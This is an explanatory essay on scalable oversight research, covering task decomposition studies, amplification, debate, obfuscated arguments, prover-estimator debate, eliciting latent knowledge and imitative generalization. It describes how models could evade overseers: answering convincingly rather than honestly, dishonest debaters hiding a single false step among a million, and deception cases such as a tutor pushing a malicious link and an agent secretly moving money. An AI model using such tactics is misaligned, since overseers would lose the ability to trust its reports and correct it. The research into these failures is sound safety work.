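Splitting questions helped most clearly when they were about facts. A typical question asked for a politician who joined a council in the same year as two other events. Each fact can be looked up separately, and the model identified the lookups where its uncertainty was high, so nearly half of the subtasks went to people. The relay player who received one clear next step was in much the same situation. The majority answer improved on only two of the twenty questions, but the share of individual answers that were correct rose from 32% to 49%.

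The gain on long stories is harder to attribute to people. The model passed only about one subtask in 200 to them, and the result exactly matched the model's accuracy when working alone. Xu and colleagues think the subtasks helped by focusing attention on the relevant passages. A simpler explanation is that people reading a whole story did worse than the model, and the new system mostly gave the model's answers. On the very hard questions, the 18-point gain came from two correct answers, one about a note in a Scarlatti sonata and one about the permeability of textiles.

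The graduate-level science questions required people to consider several constraints at once, such as the symmetry of a molecule and the steps of its synthesis. On some of these questions, the model answered every subtask with confidence of at least 0.9, sent none to a person, and still reached the wrong conclusion. On some logic puzzles, the model translated each statement into symbols correctly but never made a subtask of solving the puzzle.

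The results on deception are the most important for oversight. Participants read a conversation or a record of an AI system's actions and had to say whether its behaviour was suspicious. When the model split these questions into subtasks, all 17 final answers were wrong. Random yes-or-no answers would do that about once in 131,000 attempts, so something must have gone wrong systematically. (The paper's introduction gives the change on these tests as zero points, but its detailed results show accuracy falling to zero.)

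In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while discussing gardening. The model produced ten subtasks about removing weeds, choosing plants for ground cover and keeping cats away. In another case, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorized account. The model produced fourteen subtasks on things like spreadsheet columns and payment checks, answered all of them confidently and sent none to a person. Neither list included a subtask on whether the AI system was behaving suspiciously. Both are simple examples of what Yudkowsky feared would happen, that workers who each understand only their own step cannot tell what the whole is doing.

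Sending the uncertain parts to people could not fix this, because the model was confident about plants and spreadsheets, with good reason. In a separate analysis of all 306 deception items, Xu and colleagues found that its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. A better rule for when to ask a person therefore needs a signal other than the model's confidence.

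The study had only 17 test questions on deception and used one model and one way of splitting questions, so the figure of zero may not be typical. The researchers suggest telling the model what kind of question it has to split. For a conversation that may involve deception, the model would then write questions about whether each part of the assistant's behaviour fits its stated purpose.

### A better score with fewer corrections

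*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tried a revised method on a much larger set of 3,957 questions, all related to overseeing AI. A Gemini model first stated the overall objective and then explained why each subtask was relevant to it. The person could edit the model's answers, fill in missing ones and review the final response. If parts of the question remained unresolved, the model could split them again.

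Overall accuracy rose from 62.5% for unaided people to 64.5%. People's accuracy rose by 11.5 points where Gemini's own answer was right, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% where it was wrong.

Gemini was wrong on about 37% of the questions. Unaided people were right and Gemini wrong on about 13% of all questions, but with assistance this fell to about 8%. A perfect referee choosing between the person's answer and Gemini's would have scored almost 77% with the unaided answers and only about 71% with the assisted ones. The assistance made people more accurate overall but less useful for correcting Gemini's mistakes.

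One likely reason is that the model left them little to do. On a test of cultural knowledge, it answered 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none for the person to answer. Most people were in effect checking the model's work, and people tend to agree with work they are checking. The same pattern appeared with plans for household robots and similar agents. Accuracy dropped from 89.7% to 84.9% on plans that contained unsafe actions, though it improved on safe plans. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison does not show that the assistance caused these changes.

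For iterated amplification, this matters more than the two-point gain. If help from X makes H more likely to repeat X's mistakes, distillation will teach those mistakes to the next version, and a higher average score could hide the problem. Researchers testing amplification should therefore report how often H is right when X is wrong, as well as how often H is right overall.

### Splitting up a decision or an area of expertise

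Decomposition can also help people say what they want before a model does any work. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, had models write website requirements for users who were not software developers. A user might begin with only "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform". The system turned this into a tree of smaller decisions, such as how to display recipes, and let the user choose or rank options. Users could also answer that they didn't know or didn't care. After each answer, the system revised the rest of the tree.

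The researchers derived detailed requirements from 37 real websites and treated them as what the users wanted. They then measured what share of the requirements appeared in each model's document.

| Model writing the document | No questions | Ordinary conversation | Tree of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 36% | 55% |

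Zhou and colleagues highlight a 54% improvement for Gemini when it uses the tree instead of ordinary conversation. But ordinary conversation made Gemini's documents worse than asking no questions at all. Compared with asking no questions, the tree's improvement is about 19% for Gemini and only about 4% for Claude.

The gains are still relevant to amplification, where H's choices are supposed to define the goal. People may find it much easier to choose between two options than to write a full specification, and seeing the tree can remind them of things they would have forgotten. However, in the main results, a language model played the user and was given the full requirements. A real user may not know what they want until they see it, and may pick whichever option the system presents most attractively.

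The reference documents also supply an answer key. Experiments of this kind use sandwiching, in which a non-expert supervises a capable model on a task that experts can evaluate. The experts judge only the finished work, and their verdict shows how well the supervision worked. But sandwiching can only cover tasks that some expert understands, so applying the results to work beyond every expert requires assuming that oversight will fail in the same ways there.

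*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) presents a way to measure an AI's accuracy when no single person knows the answers. The method divides the work by expertise instead of by subquestion. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but can still say that the problem is not heart disease. For each multiple-choice question, the researchers pick an option at random and ask the relevant specialist whether it is correct. The specialist usually rules it out.

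A model that gives the right answer always avoids the rejected option. A model that gives a wrong answer still avoids it with probability (*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1), because the rejected option is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones. If *q* is the share of questions on which the model avoids the rejected option, its accuracy is therefore

*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

With four options and *q* = 90%, the accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. Ruling out one option gives less information than naming the right one, so the estimate needs more data. In this example, about 3.9 rejections give the same precision as one full answer.

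Yin and colleagues also used these estimates to choose between designs for AI agents, so the rejections can guide development as well as measure it. The method avoids the problem of the lost question because every specialist judges an option as an answer to the same full question. It relies on specialists being right when they rule out an option, and on the correct answer being among the options. A proposal for a new transit system doesn't come with a list of options, so the overseer would still have to decide which questions to ask about it.

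## What decomposition may leave hidden from the overseer

An overseer can split a question well, get a sensible answer to every part and still miss something the model knows. Suppose X has learned that a certain pattern in ground surveys often comes before a tunnel collapse. X uses the pattern to forecast repair costs, but nobody asks about it and no answer mentions it. H sees a high forecast, decides the city can afford the repairs, and approves the tunnel without learning of the collapse risk.

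Informed oversight, one of the two safeguards Christiano proposed in his exchange with Yudkowsky, is meant to prevent this by ensuring that the overseer knows everything the model knows that bears on its answer. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) states this requirement for plans. If a model recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences, it should also report those consequences. An overseer who could foresee the same harm as the model would give a dangerous plan a low score, and training would discourage such plans.

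The meaning of "everything the model knows" is not obvious, because a network contains numbers and no list of beliefs. Christiano addresses this with a property he calls universality. Suppose the overseer puts the chance of a collapse at 1%, while a reasonable reading of model X's computation puts it at 20%. If a sensible observer who learned both figures would move away from 1%, the overseer is missing something. An overseer is universal with respect to X if such an observer would keep the overseer's judgments under every reasonable way of reading beliefs into X.

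Amplification lets H question several copies of X, so it seems a natural way to build such an overseer, but H learns only what the copies put into their answers. X learned to answer by imitating earlier teams, so if no team ever explained the survey pattern, X has had no training in explaining it.

### Telling people what they would believe

In 2020 Christiano called information accessible if developers can check it themselves, or if a model trained on things they can check would also give it correctly. For example, a model that learns to predict the next day might also predict the next month, though Christiano considered even this kind of transfer doubtful. Other information is inaccessible. What Alice will say tomorrow is accessible, but what she is thinking may not be, even if the model represents her thoughts in order to predict her words. Similarly, people can check what a bank statement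 shows more easily than who really controls the money.

*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates the problem by describing a world that has machine learning but no Newtonian mechanics. People there could train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions and get accurate forecasts. The forecasts would be easy to check but would not teach anyone about gravity.

Suppose developers have a model, M, that predicts Alice's behaviour, and they train it further to answer questions about her thoughts. They can't check whether those answers are true, so they reward answers that sound plausible and are consistent with each other. Training could then produce an honest answerer, which translates M's internal picture of Alice into words, or a convincing answerer, which responds to every question by predicting the answer the trainers would like best. M can make that prediction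 because the trainers' reactions are accessible.

The convincing answerer gives the answer it expects the trainers to penalize least, so if it predicts them well, no other model can get a lower penalty. On questions the trainers can check, the true answer gets the lowest penalty, so the convincing answerer and the honest one agree. On other questions, the convincing answerer does at least as well as the honest one, and it does better whenever the truth sounds slightly wrong to people.

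A weak model may not understand its trainers well enough to do this, so honesty could score better at first. Early tests are therefore less reassuring, since this advantage disappears as the model improves. Consistency checks have the same weakness, because a capable model can work out which answers will pass them.

Even with perfect grading, the honest and convincing answerers would score the same, so the result would depend on which is easier to learn. The honest answerer has to translate M's concepts into human ones, while the convincing answerer needs only a short rule for substituting one question for another, because M already predicts people. Suppose training worked like a prior that halves a model's probability for each extra bit in its description. If the honest answerer took 30 more bits to describe, it would start out about a billion times less probable, and data on which both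 models score the same could not change that ratio.

Christiano suggested that a preference for models that do less computation might favour the honest answerer, because the convincing answerer first works out what is true and then decides what to say. But choosing the model that does the least computation instead of the simplest one would probably make the method less competitive. The difference in computation could also be small. A reader replied that the honest answerer has to decide what to say too, since many statements are true and it must choose which are relevant and how precisely to put them.

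Another reader questioned the example because there may be no single fact about what Alice is "really" thinking, and so no hidden answer for a model to report. This is a fair point about some mental states, but it doesn't apply to a compromised computer or damage inside a machine.

Inaccessible information also matters for competitiveness. Christiano compares relying on accessible measures to running a company entirely on tests of easy-to-check metrics. The company would let its code decay, lose its customers' goodwill and fall out with regulators, because its tests wouldn't show these losses in time. A rival that could take them into account would do better.

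Christiano therefore doubted that amplification or debate could keep highly capable AI aligned without further ideas. At some point X would have knowledge that the amplified system never puts into words, and the distilled model would not learn to report it. Corrigibility does not avoid the problem, because a model that helps people stay in control has to judge how good their situation really is, and that judgment may also be inaccessible. He still considered iterated amplification the best concrete strategy available at the time.

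### Why ordinary training may favour the wrong model

Christiano generalized the point about simplicity into an argument about the priors built into learning methods. *Universal* priors, which give some probability to every explanation a computer could represent, all lead to the same conclusions with enough data. With limited data their conclusions can differ widely, and Christiano believes that the prior implicit in neural networks differs from people's in a dangerous way.

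Suppose a direct description of the world takes *d* bits. The learning method could instead find a program that describes an intelligent agent, which then works out what the world is like. Such an agent can reason before it sees any data. It can dismiss worlds that contain no observers, for example, and so give the real world a higher prior probability than the learning method does. If the agent takes *a* bits to describe and needs only *w* further bits to pick out the real world, the indirect route is shorter whenever

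*a* + *w* < *d*.

With *d* = 1,000, *a* = 200 and *w* = 700, the indirect route takes 100 fewer bits, and a prior that halves with each additional bit would make it about 10³⁰ times as probable.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* draws two safety concerns from this argument. The first is that ordinary training may select the convincing answerer because its rule is simple. The second is inner misalignment. The agent might have its own goal and stop making good predictions once it expects no further correction.

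The argument is more convincing for idealized programs than for real networks. Nobody has measured *a*, *w* or *d* for a neural network, and training does not simply select the shortest program that fits. Christiano was unsure how serious the problem would be in practice. He wanted a solution that did not depend on the answer, which led him to imitative generalization, a method meant to replace the network's prior with a human one.

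### One false step in a million

Debate can fail even when the debaters try to put everything into words. In a recursive debate, one debater supports an answer with several subclaims, and the opponent picks one to dispute. They repeat this until the dispute is small enough for a person to judge. The method relies on an honest opponent being able to pick out a false subclaim.

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people arguing about physics problems. Their judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong. The researchers changed the rules to prevent several tricks, such as evasive answers and ambiguous wording. They found no fix for obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know the argument contains a flaw but neither can find it.

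A recipe from formal logic shows how easy these arguments are to build. Suppose a dishonest debater has to defend a false claim, F. The debater picks a statement A that neither side can settle, such as whether some enormous number has an even number of prime factors, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and the second is true because logicians count an "if" statement as true when its first part is false. If A is true, the second claim is false. The debater can split each claim the same way, using a new unknown statement each time. After twenty levels there are 1,048,576 claims, and exactly one is false.

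If one statement in a million is false, a judge who checks 1,000 of them at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it. A 50% chance would require checking half of them. The honest opponent can't point the judge to the false statement, because that would require working out whether the unknown statements are true.

The judge can't reject every argument of this kind either. When an honest debater gives a long, correct proof, a dishonest opponent can claim that it contains a mistake somewhere. Whether the proof is correct or flawed, the judge sees a long argument, a series of checks that all pass, and an opponent who can't identify a specific mistake.

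Random checks work if the conclusion still holds when a few steps are wrong. Suppose an argument fails only if at least 10% of its steps are wrong. If it does fail, 44 random checks have about a 99% chance of finding a wrong step, however long the argument is.

The honest arguments in the physics debates were often not very robust. Barnes and Christiano drew up two partial trees of honest arguments, and each had about 30 claims with less than half the tree filled in. To side with the honest debater, judges often had to be at least 99% confident about the claims at the bottom, which is hard for people who don't know the subject. Barnes and Christiano could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying, and found no reliable way to distinguish them from honest ones.

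This greatly reduces what debate can guarantee in theory. With debaters of unlimited ability, a judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the full argument is exponentially long. With realistic debaters, Barnes and Christiano conclude that the judge can trust only answers to problems in a smaller class called MA. The arguments for these answers are short enough for a debater to write out in full and a checker to read, so a recursive debate adds little.

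*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why writing out every step of an AI's calculation is often impractical. A calculation that is short for an AI can be extremely long in a form people can judge. For instance, if the argument's length were the cube of the calculation's length, a 10,000-step calculation would become a trillion-step argument.

### Obfuscation in amplification

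Amplification has no opponent, but like debate it relies on trusting a large tree after looking at a small part of it. One reply in the discussion below *Debate update* describes the equivalent problem as a decomposition that includes questions the model can't answer. Unless H unpacks the whole tree, H may be unable to tell a bad decomposition that gives a wrong answer from a good one that gives a right answer.

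Suppose H wants to know whether a very large number *N* is prime, and doesn't know that *N* is the product of two large primes. H divides the numbers from 2 to √*N* into a million intervals and asks copies of X whether each contains a factor. X can't find the factor, so it answers "no" every time. It is right about 999,999 intervals and wrong about one, and H concludes that *N* is prime. X is 99.9999% accurate on these subquestions, so H can't tell from the high average score that anything is wrong. H could have used a fast primality test instead, which can show that a number has factors without finding them. H would therefore need to know which decomposition suits X's knowledge.

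The danger depends on how X learns. If X only copies the team's answers, training doesn't reward it for choosing bad decompositions, though H may still choose one by accident. If X learns by winning approval, it is rewarded for any decomposition that makes a wrong answer look right, which makes it much more like a dishonest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought obfuscated arguments might be an important limit on both amplification and debate.

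### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose rules under which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One model, the prover, gives an answer and breaks it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely the claims are to be true. A round goes as follows:

1. The prover states whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and supports the claim with a set of subclaims.
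2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
3. The protocol draws a set of true and false values from those probabilities and works out what they imply for the current claim. The prover gains if this differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim in the next round.

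In the last round, human judgment replaces the estimator's probabilities. Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses.

Suppose the prover defends a false answer with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can win by giving the answer a probability of zero and each subclaim 90%, and adding that exactly one subclaim is false. These figures are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from comparing them. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimator's 90% is only 10 points off. If the prover obfuscates again, the error falls to about one point.

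An honest prover also has to be able to win. This requires stability, which means that if each subanswer is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the main answer is wrong with probability at most *ρε*, where *ρ* is a fixed number. For example, suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. The claim fails if ten of the favourable findings are wrong, because only 30 of the 60 remain. If ten of the 40, chosen at random, were always wrong, each favourable finding would be wrong with probability 1/4 and the claim would always fail, so *ρ* is 4.

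A proof with 1,000 essential steps is much less stable, with *ρ* = 1,000. A dishonest estimator could deny the theorem outright while doubting each step by only 0.1%, and the prover would have little to gain from challenging any step. With *ρ* = 4, an estimator that completely denies a true claim must be wrong about some subclaim by at least 25 percentage points, or its estimates will be inconsistent. Because the rewards grow by a factor of *ρ* each round, the penalty for this smaller error is still large enough to deter lying.

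The main theorem has two parts. Let *d* be the depth of the decomposition. If the prover can correctly answer every question in a stable decomposition, it can expect a reward of at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ against any estimator. And for any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average reward to at most

*P*(correct)/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ + *η*,

where *P*(correct) is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and *η* is a small margin. Making the margin smaller requires a larger estimator. The theorem needs stability only for the first part. If the prover can't find a stable argument, the protocol may reject a correct answer, but it does not reward a false one.

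A second theorem applies if training reaches an equilibrium in which the estimator always responds well to the prover's strategy. If both assumptions hold for all but a fraction *ε*/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ of questions, the prover answers more than 1 − 5*ε* of them correctly. With *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 5, the theorem guarantees 95% accuracy only if each assumption fails on no more than about two questions in a million.

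Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the estimator's effort as comparable to the prover's, but the bound on that effort is large. It grows in proportion to *q* · 2³𐞥 · *n* · *d*²/*η*², where *n* is the length of the question and *q* is the number of subclaims per claim. With ten subclaims per claim and the figures above, the bound is about 5 × 10²² times *n*, leaving out a constant factor. The complete argument would have only 100,000 claims at the bottom, so in this case reading them all would take less work. A real estimator may need far less than the bound, and the method is meant for much longer arguments with *ρ* far below *q*. Still, the theorem does not show that the protocol is practical for arguments of ordinary size.

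The theorem has also changed since 2025. Its first version defined stability in a way that made the main proof fail, and a revision in July 2026 corrected this.

### What the new protocol leaves open

Barnes replied in detail to Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a plain summary of the first version. She was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem. Her original problem was to distinguish long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and she didn't think the protocol solved the examples she had first given. The protocol protects the judge by rejecting unstable arguments, whether honest or obfuscated. Irving agreed with her assessment.

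Barnes sees two remaining hopes. The first is that obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, either because they are hard to build or because short, stable arguments support most of a model's knowledge. Her debaters might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. The second is that a better protocol might detect whether the debaters would be able to find a flaw if there were one. For example, a mathematician can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma is sound, but can't tell which interval contains a factor.

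Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. It is unknown whether most important questions can be divided this way.

The protocol also assumes that the two models know roughly the same things. A reader asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that they should be the same model or similar ones, and that a much stronger prover could hide things. Another reader asked about biased judges, such as people who find cheerful claims more probable. Irving considers this a serious and separate problem, because with biased judges even checking the entire tree would give a bad answer.

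*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, therefore treats a solution to obfuscated arguments as only one of several requirements. Debate also needs good human input and a guarantee that training explores enough possible behaviour.

### Knowledge that comes with no argument

All these protocols assume that there is an argument people can follow. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowing something through step-by-step reasoning from knowing it through patterns learned from data. A person may be sure that one tower of cards is steadier than another, with no reason to give except that similar hunches have been right before. Barnes cites an example of Christiano's in which a model learns to translate without any translated text. The model could interpret a sentence correctly because that reading fits millions of other sentences, and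 no short chain of steps would show that the reading is right.

In December 2021, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu made this the centre of a report on eliciting latent knowledge, meaning knowledge that a model has but doesn't report. Their main example is a model that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, the model may represent the theft while the people watching see nothing wrong. The developers want to train a "reporter" that answers questions from the model's knowledge, but they could instead get the convincing answerer, which here predicts what a person watching the camera would believe.

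Amplification and debate would try to solve this by helping people understand the vault as well as the model does. But the report argues that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, may acquire knowledge with less computation than research can. It keeps any adjustment that improves the predictions, even if nobody can explain why the adjustment works. A team that has to justify each step might need vastly more computation to reach the same understanding. If developers trained the model only as far as the team could follow it, the method would no longer be competitive.

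Because the report dealt with worst cases, it needed to describe only a plausible way the strategy could fail, not show that the failure was likely. Barnes concedes that knowledge without a compact, stable argument may be relatively rare. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the debate safety case, cites experience with current language models. He expects them to keep generalizing usably from tasks people can verify to less well-defined ones, and thinks debate is worth using if it makes that generalization more reliable without requiring too many extra resources.

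Experience of this kind is evidence against the claim that models will be useless or obviously deceptive on looser questions. It is much weaker evidence about whether a model is an honest reporter or only a convincing one, since both would look good to the people using them. Testing that would require cases where researchers know the truth, the model has learned it, and the people grading the model believe something else.

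Another reader doubted that any method could recover inaccessible information without reducing performance or creating a new weakness, reasoning that safety and performance may trade off.

Christiano's work moved away from decomposition. About a year after proposing imitative generalization, he wrote that its background knowledge would probably have to reflect the structure of the ordinary network, according to *Notes on Learning the Prior*. When Filan (2021) interviewed him in December 2021, he was at the Alignment Research Center, which published the report on latent knowledge. The center went on to study heuristic arguments, which are formal but uncertain explanations of why a network behaves as it does. A computer could use such an explanation, without any person having to follow it, to flag a prediction that the network makes for an unusual reason. For example, it could flag a predicted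 image of the diamond that no longer depends on the diamond being there.

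## Imitative generalization: learning background knowledge a person can read

In an April 2021 interview with Filan, Barnes gave an example of knowledge that comes without a supporting argument. Two debaters disagree about whether to approach a physics problem using energies or forces, and each can only report that their approach has worked better on past problems. A judge could settle this by going through the past problems, but there might be a million of them, and another dispute of the same kind could come up in the next debate.

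Imitative generalization goes through the data once, in advance, and produces a body of background knowledge, Z, that people can consult. Z might include which kinds of physics problem are easier to solve with energies. A debate could then end either with a statement from Z or with a step of reasoning that the judge can check.

### From a forecaster to a formula

Let D be a set of questions *x* with known answers *y*. Let D\* be a set of questions without known answers, drawn from a different distribution. In *Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020), D might contain forecasting questions from the last few years, and D\* might contain questions about the coming years that matter for planning.

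The usual approach is to train a network on D and run it on D\*. The network may learn to be convincing instead of honest, and how it generalizes depends on technical details, such as whether training favours small weights. Christiano would prefer the forecasts of a person who had learned everything that could be learned from D, and he works towards this from two easier cases.

If both sets are small, nobody needs machine learning. A person studies D, draws the lessons from it and forecasts every case in D\*.

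Now suppose D is still small but D\* contains a million questions. The developers pick 10,000 of these questions at random and pay people who have studied D to answer them. They then train a model, *f*, to predict the people's answers, and use *f* to answer the other 990,000 questions. The people have already generalized from past to future, so *f* only has to predict how they would answer more questions from the same set.

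The method itself is for a D that is too large to study. It may contain billions of examples, while a person has time for a few pages. Z is those few pages, and people make two kinds of judgment about it. Prior(Z) is how probable they find it that Z is true before they see how well it fits D. *P*(*y* | *x*, Z) is the probability they give to answer *y* if they take Z for granted. The developers look for the Z that maximizes

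log Prior(Z) + Σ log *P*(*y* | *x*, Z),

where the sum runs over all the cases in D. Logarithms turn a product of many probabilities into a sum, and totals closer to zero are better. If Z leads people to give a known answer a probability of 90%, that case adds about −0.1 to the total. If they give it only 10%, the case adds −2.3.

For epidemic forecasts, Z might contain rules for extrapolating trends, a few background assumptions, and estimates of quantities such as R₀, the number of people one infected person infects. No one has to read all of D, because each person reads Z and judges a single past outbreak, and a computer adds up the results.

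### The training steps

Even with the work divided like this, people could not make every judgment. Testing 10,000 candidate texts on a million cases would take ten billion of them. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, therefore uses three models that learn to predict what people would answer. The training goes as follows:

1. People judge how plausible some candidate texts are, and how likely various answers to questions from D would be if a given text were true. One model learns to predict the first kind of judgment, and a second model learns to predict the other.
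2. The developers search for the Z with the highest total score, using the two models in place of people.
3. As the search reaches new kinds of text, people judge some of those as well, and both models train on the new judgments.
4. People receive the winning text, Z\*, and use it to answer a random sample of questions from D\*.
5. A third model learns from these answers and then answers the rest of D\*.

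The fresh judgments in step 3 are necessary because a search tends to find texts that the first model overrates. Similarly, the Atari agents described earlier found behavior that their reward model overrated when they trained on it after people had stopped updating it.

The search for Z is itself difficult. Developers training a network can calculate which small change to each weight would reduce its errors, but they can't do this for the words of a text. Barnes suggests that people could propose versions of Z and a model could learn to make similar proposals.

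She also considers it unreasonable to ask people for the probability that several pages of text are true, and would have them compare two texts instead. This suits a search, which only has to determine whether a change improves the score. But plausibility has to be weighed against fit, so the developers need to know how much more plausible one text is than the other. Christiano suggests asking people for the ratio of the two probabilities. If they find one text 1,000 times as plausible as another, for example, the texts' log priors differ by about 6.9.

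The purpose of using several models is that none of them has to cope with a distribution shift.

| What the model predicts | What it trains on | What it is used for |
|---|---|---|
| How plausible people find Z | Texts from the current stage of the search | Other texts from that stage |
| What people would answer about D, given Z | Some cases from D, with those texts | Other cases from D, with those texts |
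| What people would answer about D\*, given Z\* | A random sample of D\* | The rest of D\* |

In every row, the cases in training and in use come from the same pool, so they are IID. Only the people who apply Z\* have to generalize from D to D\*.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that IID is an idealization, since real data does not come from a fixed distribution and a model might learn to keep track of time. For example, next year's questions are not random draws from this year's pool. Developers could have people answer a sample of the new questions, as long as Z\* is still a good guide to them. Christiano accepts that the distribution will change once a model is in use, but regards this as the normal problem of making a model robust. Without Z\*, the developers would not even know which answers to train the model to give.

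### Huskies on snow

Barnes illustrates the method with photographs of dogs. The people labeling them know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart, and no guidebook exists. All the huskies in D happen to be on snow, while some of those in D\* are on grass.

Here Z is a set of labelling instructions. One candidate describes a husky as a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog, and another as an image with many white pixels in the lower half. Both descriptions work on D, and a network trained on D could easily learn the second. A person who has never heard of huskies would still prefer the first, because breeds normally differ in appearance rather than in what the dogs stand on.

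Some made-up numbers show how the method chooses between the rules. Suppose D has 1,000 images.

| Rule for "husky" | Log prior | Fit to D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf-like dog | −5 | −100 | −105 |
| White pixels below, equal fit | −15 | −100 | −115 |
| White pixels below, better fit | −15 | −80 | −95 |

With natural logarithms, a gap of 10 in the log prior means people find the wolf-like rule about 22,000 times as plausible as the other. If both rules fit equally well, this gap is enough to select the wolf-like rule. Labellers then see a photograph of a husky on grass along with the instructions, and most will label it correctly. The final model learns from their labels.

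In the last row, the white-pixel rule wins because it fits slightly better. A fit of −100 on 1,000 images means that people typically give the right label a probability of about 90.5%, while a fit of −80 means about 92.3%. This difference of less than two percentage points per image is enough to outweigh odds of 22,000 to one against the rule. With 10,000 images, a difference about a tenth as large would be enough. The human prior is therefore most useful when the data barely distinguish between the candidates.

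The white-pixel rule could fit better if some photographs were blurred, so that labellers could see the snow but not the dog. Snow is good evidence of a husky in D. The best Z would describe huskies as wolf-like dogs and add that the photographers of D took their husky pictures in winter. If people gave this text a log prior of −8 and it fitted at −80, it would score −88 and beat both simpler rules. Labellers would also know not to rely on snow in D\*. The human prior therefore protects against a misleading pattern only if the search finds a sensible text that explains the pattern about as well.

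Barnes and Filan discussed a more serious version of the problem in their interview. One possible Z is an instruction to copy the output of a large neural network that has already learned D. Suppose this instruction fits the 1,000 images with a log likelihood of −10. It would lose to the wolf-like rule only if people gave it a log prior below −95, which is a probability of less than one in 10⁴¹. Someone who thought the network had a 1% chance of also working on new photographs would give the instruction a log prior of −4.6. It would then win easily, and the developers would again be trusting a network without knowing how it generalizes. Barnes hoped that a Z that makes the network's structure understandable to people could score higher than an instruction to trust it blindly, but she did not know how to write one.

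A commenter on Barnes's post doubted that people can assign sensible priors even to fairly simple statements, and suggested that this is the main reason we need science. Barnes replied that developers have no better prior available than that of a person with AI assistance. If that person thinks the network's prior is better than their own, they can adopt it. The method should therefore be no worse than ordinary training by that person's standards, but it can't protect them if they trust the network by mistake.

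The method is for subjects that have no guidebook and whose patterns are too complicated for people to work out from a few examples. Barnes doesn't suggest using it for dogs, because in practice developers would give the labellers a guidebook or let them study the labelled photographs and make their own notes.

### The resemblance to a Bayesian update

Bayes' rule describes how someone should revise their beliefs when they see new data. If the cases in D are independent once Z is fixed, the probability of Z after seeing D is proportional to

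Prior(Z) × Π *P*(*y* | *x*, Z),

where Π means that the probabilities for all the cases are multiplied together. The logarithm of this expression is the objective from *Learning the prior*. The winning Z is therefore the text that people would consider most probable if they could update on all of D. People supply the prior and work out what Z implies for each case, and the computer does the part that would take them too long.

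Ellis (2023) built a model of human concept learning on the same principle. A language model proposes hypotheses in plain language, and the system reweights them by how well they fit the examples and by a prior estimated from human data.

In its simple form, though, the method keeps only one Z, whereas a full Bayesian would keep every hypothesis and weight each by its probability. Suppose one theory of an epidemic has a 40% probability after the update and three others have 20% each. The leading theory predicts that cases will rise, and the other three predict a fall. Someone who relies only on the leading theory will expect a rise, even though a fall is more likely.

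Choosing one best text can also produce false precision. An R₀ of 2.4 might fit the data best, but only slightly better than 2.2 or 2.6. People who took 2.4 for granted would make overconfident forecasts.

Christiano avoids this by letting Z include uncertainty. For example, Z could be the statement that R₀ lies between 2 and 3, with all values in that range equally likely. Z is then a distribution over hypotheses, and the prior term becomes a penalty for how far this distribution is from what people believed at the start, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Barnes likewise told Filan that the method should find the best distribution rather than a single best guess.

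Barnes writes that this version gives exactly the same result as a correct Bayesian update. This is true if people score each case by averaging the log probabilities under the different hypotheses in Z. But a person who reads Z will more naturally average the probabilities themselves to give one overall probability, and the logarithm of that number generally differs from the average of the log probabilities.

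A coin example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, the two hypotheses seem equally plausible at first, and 60 of 100 tosses come up heads. By Bayes' rule, the 90% hypothesis is now about 10¹⁹ times as probable as the other. But if people give one overall probability for each toss, the highest-scoring Z puts only about 62% on the 90% hypothesis, because the mixture then predicts heads about 60% of the time. This mixture forecasts the coin better than the Bayesian answer does, since neither hypothesis is right.

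*Notes on Learning the Prior* finds some ambiguity in what Christiano intended. It assumes the method produces a single best guess, because its author sees no way to get anything else from the concrete descriptions.

### Facts hidden in the predictor

Charlie Steiner asked what stops *f* from storing the facts itself. A network can store far more information than a few pages of text. If *f* memorized what huskies look like, Z could stay almost empty, and people would have little to read or judge.

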